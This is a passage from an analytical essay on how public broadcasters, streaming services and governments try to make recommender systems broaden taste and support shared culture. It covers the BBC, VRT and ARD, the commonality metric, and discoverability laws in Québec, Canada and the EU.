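A rough calculation from the table supports them. To match the mix of available videos, the editors would have had to move about 52 per cent of their recommendations to other categories, and the algorithm about 49 per cent. Viewers' clicks differed from the recommendations they saw by only about 10 per cent for the editors and 8 per cent for the algorithm. The number of videos overstates how much information programming is available, because news clips are short and go out of date quickly. To match the mix by running time instead, the editors would still have had to move about 39 per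 cent of their recommendations and the algorithm about 33 per cent.

The comparison can't establish that people simply watch whatever a broadcaster puts in front of them. The algorithm learned from what viewers had watched before, so much of the effect attributed to the recommender may come from viewers' existing preferences. Editors also know which programmes are popular. To separate the effect of recommendations from those preferences, the broadcaster would need to show a random group of viewers more cultural programmes than their history suggests and see whether they clicked on more of them. De Zoeten and colleagues recommend experiments, though mainly with a larger share of algorithmic recommendations.

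The data have other gaps. The researchers had to reconstruct the editors' choices from archived copies of the website, which were complete for only 11 of the 15 days. The broadcaster deleted half of the clicks at random to protect privacy. Each video could belong to only one category, so a documentary about Rembrandt might count as education rather than culture, and the algorithm may have recommended more culture than the table shows.

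Still, both German studies give reason to doubt that editors' choices necessarily serve culture. In ARD's test, the editors' list was slightly more varied than the personalised ones, but almost everything on it was a hit. Editors who have to attract a large audience to the front page will choose popular items. Editors asked to introduce people to new music would presumably choose differently, but neither study tested such editors.

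### From the BBC's values to its home page

The BBC involves its editors much earlier, while data scientists are still building the recommender. The data scientists first look for models that are accurate on past data and cover enough of the catalogue. Editors and product managers then help choose between them, for example by deciding whether a gain in accuracy is worth a loss of coverage. Editors also compile a set of awkward cases, including political, legal and distressing material, and rate what the prototype recommends alongside them. The data scientists adjust the prototype until the ratings are good enough, and the BBC releases it only if the quality holds up for some weeks.

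For *Public service algorithms* (2025), Iordache, Martin and Johnson interviewed eight people at the BBC and eight at VRT, the public broadcaster for Flanders, in 2024. The BBC interviewees described "business rules" that editors and engineers write into the recommender. These can block old programmes, give others more weight, or make sure a programme about eating disorders appears only when it is highly relevant. Such rules could also give more weight to opera or a hit quiz show.

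This process is good at preventing embarrassment and harm. An editor can see at once that a comedy shouldn't follow a report about a massacre, but will find it much harder to tell from a list of recommendations whether a viewer's interests will have grown by next year. The BBC has judged live recommenders mainly by how often people click, which its own staff have called naive. Staff have considered measuring whether people come back, as Spotify and Netflix do, but expect this would also miss much of what the BBC is for.

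The BBC's chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that a public service algorithm is about the "trade-off between growth and breadth". The officer said the algorithm should first learn what people like and give it to them, then offer more breadth once the BBC has earned its place with them. This order is understandable, since people can't discover anything on a service they have stopped using. But by the time the BBC turns to breadth, it will have collected months of evidence that viewers like what it has been showing them.

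*Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what can happen in those months. The researchers set up accounts on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, and played two programmes a week on each. They played only arts programmes on one account, only religious programmes on another and only international affairs programmes on a third. On a fourth, the general account, they played whatever the home page displayed most prominently. For six weeks in April and May 2025 they recorded the home page daily and counted how many of its 100 most prominent programmes dealt with arts, international affairs or religion.

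Without signing in, they found 20 programmes of these kinds. The general account had 9, none of them in the top ten, while the three specialised accounts each had more than 20. Because a new user's page reflects editors' choices, the general account had in effect followed the editors' advice, and it ended up with less than half as many of these programmes as the page shown without signing in.

There was only one general account, and it had played only a couple of dozen programmes, so the choice of programmes may explain part of the drop. Real viewers also search, follow friends' advice and watch live television. The missing programmes were not all demanding, since the most common kind was travel series with famous presenters. The experiment is easy to repeat, and using fifty general accounts would show whether the drop is typical. Even after the drop, iPlayer showed more of these programmes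 than the pages that new users saw on the streaming services of ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5, which had between none and five.

Benest and colleagues also looked at trailers and at the suggestions that follow a programme, where a broadcaster could easily include something different. They found no sign that any of the four services did so. The trailers mostly advertised what was already prominent on the home page. When schedules were fixed, people often left the television on after a comedy and saw the start of a documentary. The services made little attempt to recreate this.

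BBC staff acknowledge that they have no established measure of public value for a recommender to aim at. They also acknowledge that they have no good answer to the problem of serving everyone in the country when it would be easier to serve people who already like the BBC, and that they can't yet tell viewers why they see a particular recommendation. A 2022 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also addressed the first problem. According to the University of Exeter's summary, its first recommendation to public broadcasters and regulators was to define public service value for the digital age.

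### A score for broad taste in Flanders

VRT has gone further than the BBC in making breadth a target, because its contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens people's taste. VRT measures this with a "taste score" for each user, based on how evenly their viewing is spread over six categories. The score ranges from 0 for someone who watches only drama to 100 for someone who divides their time equally among all six categories.

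According to the Flemish media regulator, whose review Iordache and colleagues cite, the average score doubled between September and December 2022 among users who had started with low scores. People with unusually low scores would tend to score higher later even if VRT did nothing. For example, a new user who has watched a single film must score 0, and almost any second choice of a different kind will raise the score. The regulator also attributed some of the increase to VRT's editors. A comparison with similar users who didn't get the taste-broadening recommendations would have shown how much the algorithm contributed.

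The score is also a strange ideal, because a viewer who spends a year exploring film, from silent comedies to Iranian drama, could stay at 0, while someone who watches a little of everything without attention could reach 100. VRT's director for audience connections wants to refine the system by giving more weight to programmes with greater public value, such as by ranking a programme about what sport does for a community above a football match. This would require judgements about content, which raises the question of who should make them.

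VRT's staff seem to have mixed feelings about the duty to broaden taste. A market research adviser said that a commercial company could just offer more of the same, and that this duty made it much harder to build an algorithm as strong as Netflix's. The manager of the streaming service said that the taste-broadening algorithm was in place and working, but that the data team now had other priorities. A contract that requires a broadcaster to build such a system doesn't ensure that anyone there will stay interested in improving it.

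VRT had revenue of about €0.5 billion in 2023 and the BBC about €6.5 billion, yet staff at both described much the same conflict between breadth and popularity, which makes it less likely that the conflict is peculiar to one organisation. But both, like ARD and ZDF, are well funded and based in countries that strongly support public media. Iordache and colleagues chose their cases partly because few broadcasters have such systems. A poorer broadcaster might buy a commercial recommender and have much less influence over what it rewards.

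### Where public value enters the system

The four broadcasters bring in public value at different points.

| Broadcaster | Main way of bringing in public value | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | Compares finished models on coverage, diversity and popularity | Which model ARD uses |
| BBC | Editors rate prototypes and write rules | What the system may show, and how prominently |
| ZDF | Tracks several metrics and adds exploration | What the system tries out on viewers |
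| VRT | Scores each user's breadth and recommends accordingly | What the system aims at for each person |

Only VRT makes breadth an explicit goal for each viewer, though ZDF partly does. ARD measures public value afterwards, which can still make a difference because a broadcaster can reject a popular model that recommends only hits. But in ARD's test, the most engaging model also did best on two of the three public value metrics, so the engineers never had to decide how much engagement to give up for variety. We would learn more about ARD's priorities from a test in which the two conflicted.

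All these metrics describe what a system recommends or how people's viewing is distributed. They don't measure whether a viewer has come to enjoy something they once couldn't, or whether different people encounter the same works. The commonality measure in the next section is meant to measure the second.

### Competition for viewers

Public broadcasters don't need engagement to make a profit, yet their staff still care about it. One reason is that viewers compare them with Netflix. The BBC's director for iPlayer feared that pushing certain programmes too hard would make the service look old-fashioned. Another reason is political, since a broadcaster that everyone pays for has to show that most people use it. Demand for personalisation also comes from civil society. In *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), D64, a German digital policy association, welcomes the joint streaming technology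 that ARD and ZDF are developing and asks for personal profiles that work across the broadcasters.

Public broadcasters find it hard to resist optimising for engagement because reach is one of their public goals. The BBC's duty to serve all audiences gives its managers a respectable reason to recommend whatever people will watch, but it doesn't require them to maximise viewing. If someone already watches iPlayer for nine hours a week, a tenth hour does little for universality and would be a good time to recommend an unfamiliar programme. A broadcaster could set a minimum for, say, the share of people who use the service each week, and aim for breadth as long as use stays above it. Using watch time as a central measure works against this, because it counts a loyal viewer's tenth hour as much as a new viewer's first.

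The effect of variety on a recommender's performance is still uncertain. VRT's adviser thinks variety weakens the algorithm, while ZDF's engineers found that forced variety helped. Both may be right if a little variety relieves boredom and a lot drives people away, as in Knight's simulations. The broadcasters could find out by giving random groups of viewers different amounts of variety for several months.

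ZDF is also well placed to run the test of lasting taste suggested earlier for Spotify, in which only a random half of the participants receive recommendations for unfamiliar work. It already surveys a panel of viewers, so with their permission it could compare what they said about the programmes with what they later sought out. The BBC could track viewers over time more easily because iPlayer requires them to sign in, while ZDF lets people watch without signing in as a matter of principle.

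## Measuring whether a public shares a culture

Every viewer in Flanders could have a perfect VRT taste score even if no two of them had watched the same programme. Public broadcasters have usually also hoped that people from different backgrounds would have some films, songs and books in common, so that they have something to talk about and some idea of one another's lives. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of how far a recommender helps with this. Born, one of the four researchers, also argues that designers should treat taste as still forming.

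### Why an average is not enough

Engineers usually judge a recommender by scoring each user's list and averaging the scores. Ferraro and colleagues object that these averages don't capture how recommendations shape the culture of a whole population. They think recommenders, including those of commercial services, should follow public service media's principles of universality, diversity and citizenship. By universality they mean giving people common experiences.

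The idea of cultural citizenship combines these principles. In 1950 the sociologist T. H. Marshall described citizenship as having civil, political and social elements. Later theorists added a cultural element in response to migration and globalisation. This element includes the right of different groups to appear in public culture, to be portrayed with dignity, and to keep their own identities.

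The cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote that the quality of life of Black people and other ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about the Black experience. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotion is part of ethical reasoning, so citizens need varied works that engage their feelings in order to understand one another. A service that recommends films by Black directors mainly to Black viewers may please those viewers but do little to inform the rest of society about the Black experience. The average number of such films seen per person can hide this, because a few enthusiasts who see a great many can raise the average even when most people see none.

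The argument assumes that seeing the films leads to understanding. That is an empirical claim, and a film can also confirm a stereotype. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no later outcome to check their measure against. Nobody has shown that people become more tolerant when a recommender scores well on the measure.

### From one list to a whole public

The calculation starts with a category that editors choose, such as West African film, and a ranked list of recommendations for each user. The user looks down the list from the top and may stop at any point.

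familiarity = the sum, over all positions, of the chance of stopping there × the share of the category's works seen by then

If p is the chance that a user goes on from one work to the next, the chance of stopping at position k is (1 − p) × p^(k − 1). An easier way to work out the sum is to add up the chances that the user reaches each work in the category, then divide by the number of works in the category. Suppose p is 0.9 and the category has four films. The user is certain to see the film at the top of the list, which counts as 1, and has a 0.9^10, or 0.35, chance of reaching the one in eleventh place. If the other two aren't on the list, the user's familiarity is 1.35 ÷ 4, or 0.34.

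Ferraro and colleagues treat this number as the probability that the user becomes familiar with the category. They then multiply the probabilities for all users:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

If one user has a familiarity of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the product is 0.09. If both have 0.5, the average is the same but the product is 0.25. For the same average, the product is therefore higher when a system spreads familiarity more evenly, and it falls to zero if any user has no chance of meeting the category. With a thousand users at 0.5, the product has about 300 zeros after the decimal point, so the researchers use logarithms, which rank the systems in the same order.

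The last step combines the categories. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of the measure, averaged them, but one category with a much larger value could dominate the result. The later version uses the Borda count, a voting method that ranks the systems separately for each category and adds up their positions. The lowest total wins. A system that comes first for West African film and third for films by women gets 4, and loses to one that comes second and first, which gets 3. This method ignores how large the gaps between systems are. It also only compares systems with one another, so a broadcaster's recommender could win despite doing poorly in every category, as long as the others do worse.

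The term "familiarity" overstates what the formula measures, since a film adds to the score if the user sees its title, whether or not they watch it. The score also depends heavily on the size of the category. Someone who sees 50 of 2,000 books by women scores at most 0.025, while someone who sees two of four Central African films can score 0.5, though the first person may well know women's writing better than the second knows Central African cinema. Ferraro and colleagues tested what happens when editors select only some works from a large category. A list of twenty books that everyone should have a chance to discover would be a more realistic target than all 2,000.

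### Tests on films, music and books

The first tests used film ratings from MovieLens. The most accurate of about twenty recommenders, a form of matrix factorisation, had very low commonality. A random ranking had much more, and a different form of matrix factorisation had the most.

A random ranking gives everyone a different list, but it does well on a measure of common culture because the formula counts categories, not particular works. For example, a category might contain four films, A to D, and two users might look at everything on their short lists.

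| What the two users see | Average familiarity | Commonality | Films in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| One sees A and B, the other C and D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One sees all four, the other none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike an average, commonality distinguishes the last case from the first two. But it gives the first two the same score, although only in the first could the users discuss a film they had both seen. Commonality measures whether everyone has some acquaintance with a kind of work. A broadcaster that also cares whether people share actual works would need to count the works they have in common.

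The later tests added listening records from Last.fm and book ratings from LibraryThing. Each of the three datasets had between 6,000 and 19,000 users. The categories covered women and non-binary artists, independent production, and works from Africa, Asia and other regions that recommenders tend to neglect. Ferraro and colleagues ranked a set of recommenders by commonality and by older measures, then compared the rankings using correlation. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the recommenders in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

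| Commonality compared with | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Diversity that also rewards accuracy | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Fairness (disparate exposure) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fairness (squared divergence) | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |
| Variety within each list | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Difference from what the user already likes | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

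Commonality's relation to accuracy and fairness changes from one medium to another, so neither could replace it. But variety within each list correlates with commonality at 0.73 to 0.85, which means that the two measures rank roughly 86 to 93 per cent of all pairs of recommenders in the same order. An engineer who chose the recommender with the most varied lists would usually get one with high commonality.

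Ferraro and colleagues reply that variety is an average across users, whereas commonality requires every user to encounter the category at once. The difference is real, but it affects the ranking of recommenders only if one of them recommends a category to people who already like it and to nobody else. A better test of whether we need the new measure would include a recommender built to do this.

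The conflict between accuracy and commonality also looks weaker than it first did. In the 2022 paper, their correlation for films was −0.45 and statistically significant. The later paper used the same film ratings but found a correlation of only −0.21, probably because it combined the categories differently. In music, the more accurate systems tended to have more commonality.

The team also tried to raise commonality directly, by mixing works from the chosen categories into each person's ordinary recommendations. The system fills each place in the combined list from one source or the other with a set probability. In the film data, accuracy fell gradually as commonality rose. The method orders the works within each category to suit the individual user, so a fan of thrillers would probably be introduced to West African cinema through a thriller. This makes the introduction easier, but different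 people may get different films.

### Wider for each person, closer for everyone

Economists had studied a related question for years, though they mostly worried about too much overlap. In 2009, Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show how a recommender can broaden what each person buys while concentrating total sales on fewer products. For example, a gardener might buy only gardening books and an angler only fishing books. A system that learns from sales has the most data on bestsellers, so it recommends the same popular thriller to both. If both buy it, each now reads two kinds of book and they have one book in common, but the thriller has a larger share of total sales.

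In 2014 Hosanagar, Fleder and two co-authors examined whether personal recommendations divided iTunes users into groups that bought different music, and found the opposite. After receiving recommendations, users bought more music, which made overlap more likely, but their purchases became more alike even after accounting for this increase. In 2019 Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar reported a randomised experiment with more than a million customers of a North American retailer. Recommendations based on what other customers had bought or viewed reduced the diversity of total sales, although individual customers' purchases could become more varied. Niche products sold more but lost market share because sales of popular products grew even more.

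Newer tests on streaming services don't all follow this pattern. In Spotify's podcast experiment, individuals' listening narrowed and listeners became less alike. Netflix's improved recommender slightly increased both the number of titles each person watched and the spread of viewing across the catalogue. Part of the difference may be that a simple "customers also bought" list is weighted more towards bestsellers than these newer systems are. So there is no general answer to whether recommenders make people's choices more or less alike.

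It is also unclear which result we should want. A fall in aggregate diversity is bad for the makers of niche films, but it may give viewers more to talk about with each other. Yet if everyone watches the same three superhero films, they can have those films in common without knowing anything about West African cinema. Commonality counts shared hits only if they belong to one of the chosen categories, so it suits Hall's aim better than a simple count of overlap.

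### Fans who feel less like talking

People also share a culture by talking about it. Lee and Johar (2026), in *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, tested whether personalised content changes how much people want to have these conversations. In one experiment, 234 Spotify users heard clips from eight songs. For half of them, the songs came from their own Discover Weekly, the playlist Spotify compiles for each user. The others each heard songs from the playlist of a participant with similar taste. The researchers told people whose playlist they were hearing, then asked how much they would enjoy discussing music with friends or at a party.

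People who saw music as an important part of their identity wanted to talk about it less if they had heard their own playlist rather than someone else's, while people who cared less about music wanted to talk about it more. The same songs went to one person as a personal selection and to another as someone else's, so the songs themselves can't explain the difference.

A second experiment compared personal playlists with songs popular among people of the same age and gender. Frequent listeners rated their intention to post about their favourite musician at 5.1 out of 9 after the personal playlist and 6.0 after the popular songs. Less frequent listeners showed no significant difference. A third experiment used short videos and included a group that watched nothing. Keen viewers who watched personalised clips saw less value in discussing videos with friends than keen viewers in either of the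 other groups, so the personalised clips evidently lowered their interest.

Lee and Johar explain this by two effects. Personalised content makes people enjoy music more, but it also makes them less confident that they know about it, because a system has done the searching. In their account, casual listeners respond mainly to the enjoyment, while fans keep quiet because they want to appear knowledgeable. The experiments support both effects, but only partly explain why fans differ. When the researchers asked people to recall feeling unsure of their musical knowledge, casual listeners lost about as much interest in talking as fans did.

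Columbia Business School's *The Silencing Effect of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), a press release about the research, reports 2,988 participants across eleven experiments. Its headline claim that personalising content "is reducing conversation" goes too far, because the experiments measured what people said they wanted to do, usually within minutes, and nobody counted conversations. Casual listeners, who presumably outnumber fans, sometimes became keener to talk. But fans are often the ones who tell others what to listen to, so even a modest effect on them could matter if it lasted.

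In another experiment, fans who heard personalised music without being told it was personalised wanted to talk more than those who were told. If this holds on real services, Spotify could encourage fans to talk by dropping the words "made for you", though listeners would then know less about why they were hearing a song.

### A different cover for every viewer

In *Disoriented and alone in the “experience machine”* (2021), the philosopher Maria Brincker argues that people need to know whether others can see what they are looking at. The argument draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that a common world both brings people together and keeps them distinct. We learn what is peculiar to our own view of a film by comparing it with other people's views of the same film.

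Brincker also uses the educator Emily Style's distinction between books that are mirrors, which reflect a reader's own life, and books that are windows onto the lives of others. Style wanted every pupil to have both. A mirror is more valuable when the whole class reads it, because the pupil then sees that other people consider such a life worth reading about, which a book written for that pupil alone could not show.

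Until 2015, Netflix showed each member a predicted rating next to the average rating from all members, along with written reviews. It dropped the average that year, replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down and a percentage match in 2017, and deleted the reviews in 2018. A Netflix executive explained that stars had put people in a critical frame of mind, so they would give a sitcom a low rating and then keep watching it. Netflix saw this as a flaw in the data. Brincker thinks people were trying to tell others what was worth watching, and that Netflix took away their means of doing so.

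Netflix also changed the pictures that advertise each title. Its research had found that members looked at a title for only 1.8 seconds on average and that the picture influenced them most, so in 2017 it began choosing pictures to suit each member. In 2018 the writer Stacia L. Brown complained that Netflix had advertised the comedy *Like Father* to her with a picture of two Black actors, who she estimated were on screen for about ten minutes. The film's stars were Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. Netflix said it did not know members' race and used only their viewing history. For Brincker, the picture suggested a film about people like Brown, but the film was mainly about other people. The picture also looked like the film's official poster, so viewers could reasonably assume that the filmmakers had approved it and that everyone saw the same one.

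The argument that viewers are deceived is convincing, but the damage to shared culture is harder to establish. Everyone who clicked on *Like Father* saw the same film. Brown's complaint also spread because people compared their screens, which suggests that they were not completely disoriented. Brincker relies on company statements and news reports and offers no evidence on how many viewers feel disoriented.

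The argument about what might come next is stronger. A company could produce several versions of a film with different leads and show each viewer the one that matched best. The advertising would then be accurate, but two people discussing the film would be talking about different works. Brincker compares this with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like but cuts them off from the world. Brincker doesn't oppose personalisation as such, but suggests that services should let people switch it off, mark where it begins and ends, and offer a view of what others see. Netflix could restore the average rating without making anyone's recommendations less accurate.

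### Who chooses the categories?

The commonality formula doesn't determine which categories of work to measure, and that choice is the most important decision. A government that chose patriotic films could get an excellent score. Ferraro and colleagues assume a democratic media system and want the editors who choose the categories to answer to communities that know the work well, as Born and her co-authors do in their work on taste. In the tests, the researchers chose the categories themselves from the labels available in the data.

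Involving real communities would make the choice better informed but not necessarily easier. Critics in Dakar, Senegalese families in Paris and the organisers of a London film festival might all have a claim to speak for West African film, and they would probably choose different works. A label such as "films by women" covers both a studio comedy and an experimental documentary, so a recommender could score well by showing everybody the comedy. Editors could avoid this by naming particular works and publishing their reasons, which others could dispute.

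### Does a shared recommendation make a public?

The literary theorist Michael Warner describes a public as people who come together because something addresses them all, and who know that it does. A recommender could show the same Senegalese film to a million people on different evenings, each time labelled "for you". Commonality would be high, but the viewers would not know that others had seen the film, so they would have no reason to mention it at work the next day. Viewers of a television broadcast could assume that some of their colleagues had watched it too.

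A label such as "We're recommending this film to everyone this week" could supply some of this awareness. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning workplaces to three groups. In the first, each person would get a different film from the same category. In the second, everyone would get the same film without being told, and in the third, everyone would get the same film with the label. If people in the third group talked about the film much more than those in the second, awareness would matter as much as Warner suggests. If the first two groups talked equally little about their films, giving people the same film without telling them would have had no advantage over giving them different films from the category.

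### A common work and a person's own path

Commonality multiplies together each person's familiarity with a category, so doubling anyone's familiarity doubles the result. Raising one person from 0.01 to 0.02 has the same effect as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8, and it usually takes far fewer recommendations. A system that maximised commonality would therefore concentrate on people who hardly ever see the category, many of whom have shown no interest in it. This follows from Hall's argument, since these people know the least about it. But the recommendations can feel like an interruption to someone who is absorbed in Bulgarian choirs and wants to explore them further.

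The formula also assumes that everyone starts with the same background. A viewer who grew up on West African films would get them again along with everyone else, and Ferraro and colleagues warn that this could tire people who already have a niche interest. A better version would account for what people had already seen and not recommend these films to viewers who know them well.

For most people, the conflict depends on how much room the common works take up. A service that gave them one place in ten could introduce everyone to fifty works a year, at one a week, and leave the other nine places for each person's own interests. The woman who wants to love opera would lose very little. When the common work was *Tosca*, she would even gain something her own recommendations can't give her, because her colleagues would also have had the chance to see it, and one of them might be able to tell her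 what to listen for.

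## Laws that require cultural works to be discoverable

Some governments have decided that everyone should be able to come across certain kinds of work. Québec favours works in French, Canada's federal law favours Canadian and Indigenous ones, and the European Union favours European ones. In cultural policy, discoverability means how easily people come across a work on a digital service, including when they aren't looking for it.

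A rule can act at four different points, and a reluctant service has a cheap way to comply at each of them.

| Type of rule | What it requires | A cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A share of the catalogue, or money for new works | Buy old titles that few people will play |
| Placement | A visible position on the home page or in recommendations | Fill it with the most popular works that qualify |
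| Consumption | A share of what people actually watch or hear | Add qualifying songs to playlists for sleep and housework |
| Objective | A purpose for the recommender, such as discovery | Describe the existing system in new words |

Officials can check supply most easily, but it is also the furthest from anyone's taste.

### Québec's right to discoverability

Québec's National Assembly adopted its law unanimously in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) amends the province's human rights charter to include a right to the discoverability of, and access to, original French-language works. The right extends only as far as other laws provide, so its practical value depends on the detailed rules.

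The Act applies to every service that offers video, music or other audio online, free or paid, and to makers of televisions and devices that plug into them. Services mainly for Indigenous content are exempt. The government can add other kinds of culture, such as books, by regulation. When the minister introduced the bill, Mondaq's *Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French language content* noted that it had no exemption for services with few users in Québec or for those built on users' uploads, though the government can create exceptions.

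The Act itself sets few rules about what these services must show. People must be able to set the interface to French easily, and televisions must give access to certain French-language services without charging those services. The Act leaves the important decisions to government regulations, which can set the share of a catalogue that must be originally in French or available in a French version. They can also impose duties on how services recommend, promote or display such works. A dubbed American series would satisfy a quota for French versions but not one for works originally in French.

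The Act comes into force on dates that the government sets, and it doesn't specify a required percentage of French-language content. The percentage was still unsettled in September 2026, nine months after the vote on the Act, when the Parti Québécois proposed 30 per cent for the large platforms during the provincial election campaign (Plante, 2026, *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*).

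A platform may also negotiate substitute terms, lasting up to four years, if they achieve the Act's aims at least as well. These terms can include payments into a fund that supports French-language productions and their promotion. A platform could therefore replace its duty to recommend works with payments and leave its recommender unchanged.

If a company disobeys an order from the minister, it faces a fine of $30,000 to $300,000. The fine doubles for a second offence and triples after that, and each day counts as a separate offence. The minister must report at least every three years on how present and discoverable French-language works are and how much people consume them. Platforms have to supply the figures, but nobody outside the ministry has a right to see the documents, so outside researchers will depend on what the ministry publishes.

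Courts may have to decide whether Quebec can make such rules at all, because broadcasting in Canada is a federal matter. The law firm Cassels expected legal scrutiny in *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025). *Ottawa May Help Washington Kill Quebec’s Streaming Law* (Blake, 2026) reports that the law professor Michael Geist thinks the federal government will probably oppose the Act in court.

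### Canada's federal framework

Under the federal Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, online services are expected to clearly promote and recommend Canadian programmes in English, French and Indigenous languages. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), can ask services for a result, but Parliament barred it from ordering them to use a specific algorithm or source code.

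In a decision of 21 May 2026, the CRTC (2026) defined works as discoverable if they are available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for them. It wants services to include Canadian works in ordinary categories, playlists and recommendations, not only in a special Canadian section. Services should measure how often they show these works, how often people click on them, and how much people watch or listen to them.

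The CRTC has set no discoverability targets. It considered standard requirements premature because the industry has no accepted way to measure visibility and services don't all define a Canadian work the same way. Instead, each service will make its own commitments, starting with a baseline measurement of what it shows and what people consume. The services will then report on their progress. The CRTC expects to hold its first general review after three years of reports, and may then impose rules on the whole industry. In August 2026 the regulator confirmed that it would go ahead, but it was still settling the dates of the proceedings (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*).

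One commissioner, Bram Abramson, agreed with the direction but dissented over the timing. Abramson noted that online tools can identify a song from a hummed melody, yet services have no data feed that identifies which songs are Canadian. Abramson wanted the CRTC to start work on common definitions immediately, and compared the majority to a tailor who finishes a beautiful coat after the child has outgrown it. The dissent has a strong practical point, because if one service counts a film as shown when it appears anywhere on the page, and another only when it stays on the screen for a second, nobody will be able to compare their figures after three years.

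### What the services object to

Foreign services told the CRTC that they already make Canadian works easy to find, and that any duties should suit each platform. The regulator cannot check the first claim without baseline figures. Apple, Amazon and Google also objected to duties to handle detailed data about each title. They said these duties could be a burden, partly because the companies operate under many countries' rules, and could interfere with their dealings with rights holders. Amazon was still willing to help develop common standards. Some Canadian companies, including the cable operators Rogers and Cogeco, also preferred to leave discoverability largely to the market.

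Streamers' financial contributions have caused at least as much conflict. In May 2026 the CRTC decided that large streaming services should contribute 15 per cent of their Canadian revenues to Canadian content, three times the previous share. In June the government told it to back down and offered $600 million of public money instead (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*).

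But in November the culture minister, Marc Miller, said that the government would issue a directive asking the CRTC to set strict minimums for streamers' own investment in Canadian works. The streamers' Canadian trade association called this "concerning and confusing", according to CP24's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026). The association says that global studios and streamers already spend $5.3 billion a year on productions in Canada and another $1 billion on financing Canadian content. These figures cover supply and don't measure how often a Canadian film appears on anyone's home page.

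The United States objects too. Over the summer, Ottawa cited American demands about the visibility of Canadian works as one reason for ending trade talks, while the US trade representative said the dispute was about compulsory payments. Each government may have chosen the account that suited it, since defending culture is popular in Canada and a complaint about levies is easier to make in a trade negotiation.

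### European catalogues and the option without profiling

Europe's rules are more settled but require less of recommenders. A 2018 directive requires video-on-demand services in the European Union to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. Countries must exempt services with a low turnover or a small audience. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2021-793 du 22 juin 2021* (2021), which implemented the directive in France, sets higher minimums for services based there, at 60 per cent European works and 40 per cent works originally in French.

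Under the European Commission's guidelines, each title counts equally toward the quota, and each season of a series is one title. An old documentary that costs almost nothing therefore counts as much as a season of new drama. British programmes still count as European because the definition includes works from non-EU countries that have joined a Council of Europe convention on television. A service could fill much of its quota with British crime series that its German viewers already know.

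Prominence is a flexible term in the directive. A service can provide it through a section for European works that viewers can reach from the home page, through a search option, or by using European works in its advertising. The CRTC considers a separate section of this kind insufficient. Viewers who never open the section might see no difference in the rest of the service.

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer users at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. This applies to YouTube and TikTok but not to Netflix, which chooses its own catalogue and doesn't host what users upload.

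An unprofiled list may not be varied. It could be random, chronological or chosen by editors, but it could also be a list of the most popular items, which Netflix estimates would concentrate viewing on fewer titles. The option protects people who don't want a company to predict their taste, and it gives Filk's unprofiled spaces some legal support, but the law doesn't specify what should fill them.

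### Duties on public broadcasters' own algorithms

Governments can go further with public broadcasters, because they can write a purpose for the recommender into the broadcaster's mandate. Under Germany's interstate media treaty, the recommenders of ARD and ZDF should support open opinion formation and broad public debate. That goal comes mainly from concern about news and politics, and a broadcaster could meet it without recommending cultural works such as opera. The treaty separately requires smart TV menus to make public broadcasters easy to find.

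In its agreement with the public radio station Radio 100,7, Luxembourg asks that algorithms favour discovery. The 2023 to 2027 contract of RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, also includes duties concerning its algorithms. Of the rules discussed here, a duty to favour discovery comes closest to the cultural goal, but a breach would be hard to prove, because a recommender that suggests a new episode of a familiar programme arguably favours discovery already. A government could make the duty firmer by asking how many listeners took up an artist or genre new to them during the year, and how many were still playing it three months later.

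VRT's taste score has faults, but it at least gives the Flemish broadcaster a target it can miss, whereas a station can hardly fall short on discovery if its contract mentions the goal without saying how to measure it.

The Media Act 2024 provides for public service broadcasters' apps to have prominent places on smart televisions in Britain. In a 2026 green paper, the government is considering whether video platforms' recommenders should also have to give these broadcasters prominence, which YouTube opposes. The green paper is a consultation document and imposes no duties. It concerns broadcasters, so it offers little to independent film-makers or musicians. They might even lose by it, because reserving a place for the BBC on a crowded page leaves less room for other channels.

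Prominence for broadcasters would also work differently on YouTube than on a television menu. A menu button stays where the manufacturer puts it, whereas YouTube's recommender selects what comes next after every video and learns from what people do with each suggestion.

### What the recommender learns from a required placement

Suppose a service has shown a French-language film to 1,000 people it expected to like it, and 100 of them clicked, a click rate of 10 per cent. A new rule then puts the film at the top of everyone's home page, where another 100,000 people see it and 2,000 click.

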